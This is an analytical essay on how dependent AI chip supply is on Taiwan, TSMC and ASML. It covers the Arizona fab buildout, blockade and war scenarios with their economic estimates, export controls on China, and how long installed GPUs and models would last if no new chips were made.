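Nvidia and most other chip designers pay another company to manufacture their chips. TSMC had a record 72.5% of this contract business in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that figure includes simple chips. Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips vary. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62%, based on production capacity in 2024, while the New York Times reporter Mickle puts it at 90% in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. They probably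 define "advanced" differently. The dependence is even greater for high-end AI chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats Taiwan as their only source.

TSMC also does almost all advanced packaging, according to a New York Times article summarized in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). The memory supply depends less on Taiwan, since SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American.

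Broad statistics can hide these dependencies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD estimate that five economies account for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors, and the OECD's warning that particular products with no substitute may be far more concentrated. It also notes that an AI processor needs many ordinary chips around it, for example to manage power. Taiwan has 31% of the world's capacity for less advanced chips too.

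### Why lithography is hard to copy

ASML's machines print chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, so after 11 reflections about 2% is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). The machine therefore needs a very bright source and almost perfect mirrors. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers that hit tin droplets to produce the light.

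A rival would have to match all of these companies. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology before then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

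A chipmaker that owns ASML's lithography machines still needs experienced people to make advanced chips. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' fabs, and much of what they and the fabs' own staff know about running hundreds of manufacturing steps reliably has never been written down.

Losing ASML would be less sudden than losing TSMC, because machines already in fabs would keep printing for as long as their owners could find spare parts. Chipmakers can also print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV, so chipmakers who lost EUV could probably go back to chips of roughly that standard. This would be an expensive setback, since the A100 does only a little over half as much computing per watt as the H100 that replaced it, but developers were already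 training large language models on such chips.

### Arizona in December 2026

TSMC's complex near Phoenix is the most important attempt to make advanced chips outside Taiwan. TSMC announced it in 2020, and the first fab has been producing in volume since late 2024. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it this year.

| Arizona site | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Producing 4-nanometer chips | Since late 2024 |
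| Second fab | Building finished in 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due from September 2027 | By 2030 |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation began by July 2026 | No date found |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | No date announced |

The table combines *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) with the equipment schedule from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second fab shows why a finished building is a poor measure of supply. After finishing the building, TSMC needs about two years to install machines and get them to produce good chips consistently. Customers must then test their own designs on the new line.

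Deutscher (2026) reports in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* that TSMC's US complex should eventually have 12 fabs, at least two of them for packaging. The extra $100 billion in the headline is a mistake, since TSMC has said its total commitment remains $265 billion.

Packaging is the biggest gap in American chip production. In July, TSMC's Arizona fab made some of the first American GB300 chips, a leading Nvidia model, but TSMC flew them to Taiwan for packaging, which joins them to their memory, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports the same for every processor of that generation made in Arizona. For now, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up AI chips manufactured in the United States.

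Buyers caused some of the delay. Chips made in America cost over 25% more, and Taiwan has an unofficial rule that TSMC must use its newest technology on the island first. Mickle says American officials gave chip executives classified briefings in 2021 and 2023, but companies still placed few new orders afterward. Bill Wiseman, a McKinsey consultant, says executives think, "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed." The industry association SEMI expects $200 billion of spending to increase American capacity by half by 2030. Other countries are building too, so the American share of world chip production would still be only 10%, about the same as in 2020.

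### A blockade or a war

China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics modeled two scenarios that could cut off the island's chips. In the first, Chinese ships and aircraft blockade Taiwan. In the second, China invades, the United States intervenes in the war, and China also stops exporting its own chips.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% |
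| Output of other industries that use chips | −30% | −65% |
| World economic output in the first year | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Length assumed in the model | One year | One year |
| Length Bloomberg Economics thinks likely | Much less than a year | Perhaps a few months |

The war figures for electronics and other industries exclude China, where Bloomberg Economics expects a 30% shortfall of chips. The analysts assume that a factory's output falls in proportion to its chip supply, because a car or phone missing one essential chip cannot be sold. Stockpiles could reduce the losses, and reliance on chips that only Taiwan can make could increase them. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would reduce world output by more than 15%.

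Estimates of the economic cost vary widely. Vision of Humanity reports that a blockade would lower world output by 2.8% in the first year, about half of Bloomberg Economics' figure. The American chip industry commissioned a confidential report from McKinsey in 2022. In that report, which Mickle obtained, McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and China's by 16%.

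AI companies would probably lose a larger share of their chips than these averages suggest. TSMC does almost all the packaging, mostly in Taiwan, so a complete blockade could stop nearly all deliveries of new frontier chips until other companies learned to package them. Bloomberg Economics thinks chip inventories would run out within weeks, while McKinsey found that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains that companies cannot easily stockpile chips as they do oil, or switch to another supplier's chips without redesigning and recertifying their software.

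Recovery would depend mainly on whether the fabs survived. Undamaged fabs that had stood idle might need months to resume exports. If missiles or sabotage destroyed them, a rough guide to the rebuilding time is the first Arizona fab, which took more than four years from announcement to volume production, with help from experienced Taiwanese engineers and every equipment maker in business. Rebuilding many fabs at once would be slower. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. At that rate, replacing 100 would take more than two years, even if no other customer got any. Chatham House expects alternative sources of supply to take decades, but that estimate mainly concerns Europe, which has little advanced chipmaking to build on.

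Bloomberg Economics considers either event unlikely for now but thinks the risk of war is rising. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion within ten years. AI itself may add to the risk. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that if AI were about to give the United States alone an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. If so, the supply chain becomes more likely to break as AI gets closer to being transformative. This is a stronger reason to expect an interruption at the critical moment than any figures for copper or electricity, but it depends on a political decision whose likelihood nobody can calculate.

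### Gelsinger's warning and the ministry's reply

A blockade could also stop the fabs by cutting off Taiwan's fuel. Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until December 2024, warned of this in July 2026, citing reports that the island had less than three weeks of energy in reserve. "When you turn off a fab, it doesn't come back on for 90 days," he said, as quoted in Webull's *Intel's Most Overlooked Edge Over TSMC*. He predicted that the economic damage would exceed that of the Great Depression.

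Taiwan's economics ministry replied on July 19, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry said that nearly all of the island's chip companies had kept operating after severe earthquakes in 1999 and 2024, and that they had met foreign demand during the pandemic. It also said that Taiwan had diversified its fuel suppliers and that the state utility had kept spare generating capacity above 10% on 342 days in 2025.

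None of this shows how Taiwan would cope with a blockade. Spare power plants are useless without fuel, and having many suppliers doesn't help if no ship can dock. Taiwan did replace Qatari gas this year, but tankers from other countries could still reach the island. After the earthquakes, chipmakers restored the affected lines in much less than 90 days, which is evidence against treating that figure as a fixed rule, but they could still get electricity, parts and chemicals.

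Gelsinger's figure for reserves is also too simple. The required gas stock will rise from 11 days to 14 by 2027, according to Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026), and CSIS reports a 40-day coal reserve. Gas generates half of Taiwan's electricity, so if it ran out, TSMC would need about 18% of the remaining electricity, double its current share. The government could supply that for several weeks if it were willing to black out homes and other factories, though the fabs might already have stopped for lack of imported chemicals.

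The comparison with the Great Depression looks exaggerated. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to cut American output by 6.6% in the first year, and McKinsey estimated that losing the island's chips would cut it by 11%. But Gelsinger's main point is right, and the ministry did not dispute it. A blockade could close the fabs without damaging them, and they would stay closed for some time after it ended.

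### What restricted supply has done in China

China offers partial evidence of what happens when AI developers cannot buy the chips they want. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, and ASML has never been allowed to sell its EUV machines there. In April 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* judged that the controls seemed to have weakened China's ability to maintain a frontier AI industry. But Chinese companies have continued to release strong models, and the best are now some months behind the American ones.

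Better methods explain part of this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much computing researchers needed to develop each of a set of improvements in AI software, and how many they could still have found under various limits on computing. It concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow software progress dramatically, and that export controls were unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. Very low limits might still slow it dramatically. This is some of the best evidence that software would keep improving without new chips, but it covers only improvements already found, and later ones may need larger experiments.

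Chinese companies also got around the controls by using some smuggled chips and by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers over the internet. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets the rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips intended for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

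Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is only a forecast, because the rule is weeks old, but even the people expected to suffer most from it predict slower releases rather than an end to them.

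The situation of Chinese developers is an imperfect comparison for a worldwide loss of new chips. They can still buy domestic chips, and they can train their models on the answers of better American models, a method called distillation. If everyone lost access to new chips, there would be no better-supplied leader to copy. But the world would start with far more installed chips than Chinese companies have ever had.

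### If no new chips arrived

If deliveries of AI chips stopped worldwide, data centers would keep running, but their chips would gradually fail. Researchers have published little on how long a GPU lasts. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI supercomputer, and finds that bigger systems would need 5–20% more machines than a job requires to cover those out of service. However, a restart or repair clears many errors, so the share of machines out of service does not measure how many fail permanently each year.

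Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a better basis for an estimate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The true rate is probably lower, because technicians can repair or reset some of the faulty chips. The table shows how many installed chips would remain at that rate, at a lower rate and at a much higher one.

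| Chips lost each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Constant failure rates may be too optimistic for the later years, because electronics fail more often as they age. Power supplies, pumps and storage drives would also wear out, and a war in East Asia would make replacements scarce. Operators could take parts from failed servers and run the remaining chips more slowly and at lower temperatures.

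If deliveries stopped while computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, at least 60% of that capacity would be less than a year old.

Companies also retire chips mainly because newer ones are cheaper to run, and that reason would disappear if no new chips were available. Chips therefore leave frontier training after four years because of competition, not because they stop working. Google said in 2025 that some of its own AI chips were still fully in use after seven or eight years. Bull's figure of two to four years for replacing the hardware is a poor guide to what would happen without replacements.

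Progress would slow long before the chips ran out. Effective compute for the largest models has been growing about 15-fold a year. If no new chips arrived for a year and 9% of existing ones failed, while software kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow 2.7-fold. That much growth normally takes four or five months, so developers would fall seven or eight months behind. If software improved at half that speed, they would fall about ten months behind. By the same calculation, five years without new chips would put them three to four years behind. These figures don't include the time fabs would need to restart, or the chips that Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab could make in the meantime.

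A finished model is much harder to lose than the hardware. Even a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. One modern rack of AI chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run a model that size. Anyone can copy the models that companies publish openly. If nine-tenths of the world's AI chips failed, people could still use the best models that existed when deliveries stopped, but far fewer people could use them at once, and training a larger one would be difficult.

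If the chip industry shut down, designs, manuals and research papers would survive, but skilled workers would find other jobs or retire, taking with them the unwritten knowledge of how to run a fab. A one-year shutdown would cause little of this loss. After 15 or 20 years, engineers might have to rediscover many of the methods, and most of the chips made before the shutdown would have failed.

### A chain that can break and a chain that must

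The supply chain for AI chips will probably break eventually. If the chance of losing Taiwan's output were 2% each year, the chance of losing it at least once in 50 years would be 64%. A break would end AI only if it lasted until the installed chips and the skills to replace them were gone. Losing both would take a decade or more on the figures above, whereas published scenarios for Taiwan last a year or less, followed by several years of rebuilding if the fabs are destroyed.

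Collapse writers such as Bull and Alexander would reply that each failure weakens the companies needed to fix the others. The war scenario comes closest to this, because it would disrupt ports in China, Japan and South Korea and cut off chips, memory and materials at the same time. Governments would also have less money for rebuilding, but they would have an overwhelming military and economic reason to do it. If the fighting stayed in Asia, it would not reach ASML, Zeiss or the fabs in the United States and Europe.

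Some long-term trends support the writers who predict collapse. About two dozen companies made leading-edge chips at the start of this century, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try. TSMC's market share is at a record high, so the industry is becoming more dependent on one company even as it builds fabs abroad. These trends make a break in supply more damaging, but they don't show that the industry is losing the ability to recover. Competitors dropped out because each new generation of fabs cost more, and total output kept growing.

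If the chip supply chain were bound to break, output would stay low for years after an interruption, even with high prices and nobody preventing companies from rebuilding. Toolmakers could not find parts at any price, and fabs would have to dismantle some machines to keep others running. The cost of each new fab would rise until chip sales could no longer pay for it. Several of these signs together, over a decade and in more than one country, would be good evidence that AI cannot be sustained. Instead, TSMC is starting its fifth fab in Arizona in 2026, and the chip industry has recovered from every interruption so far.
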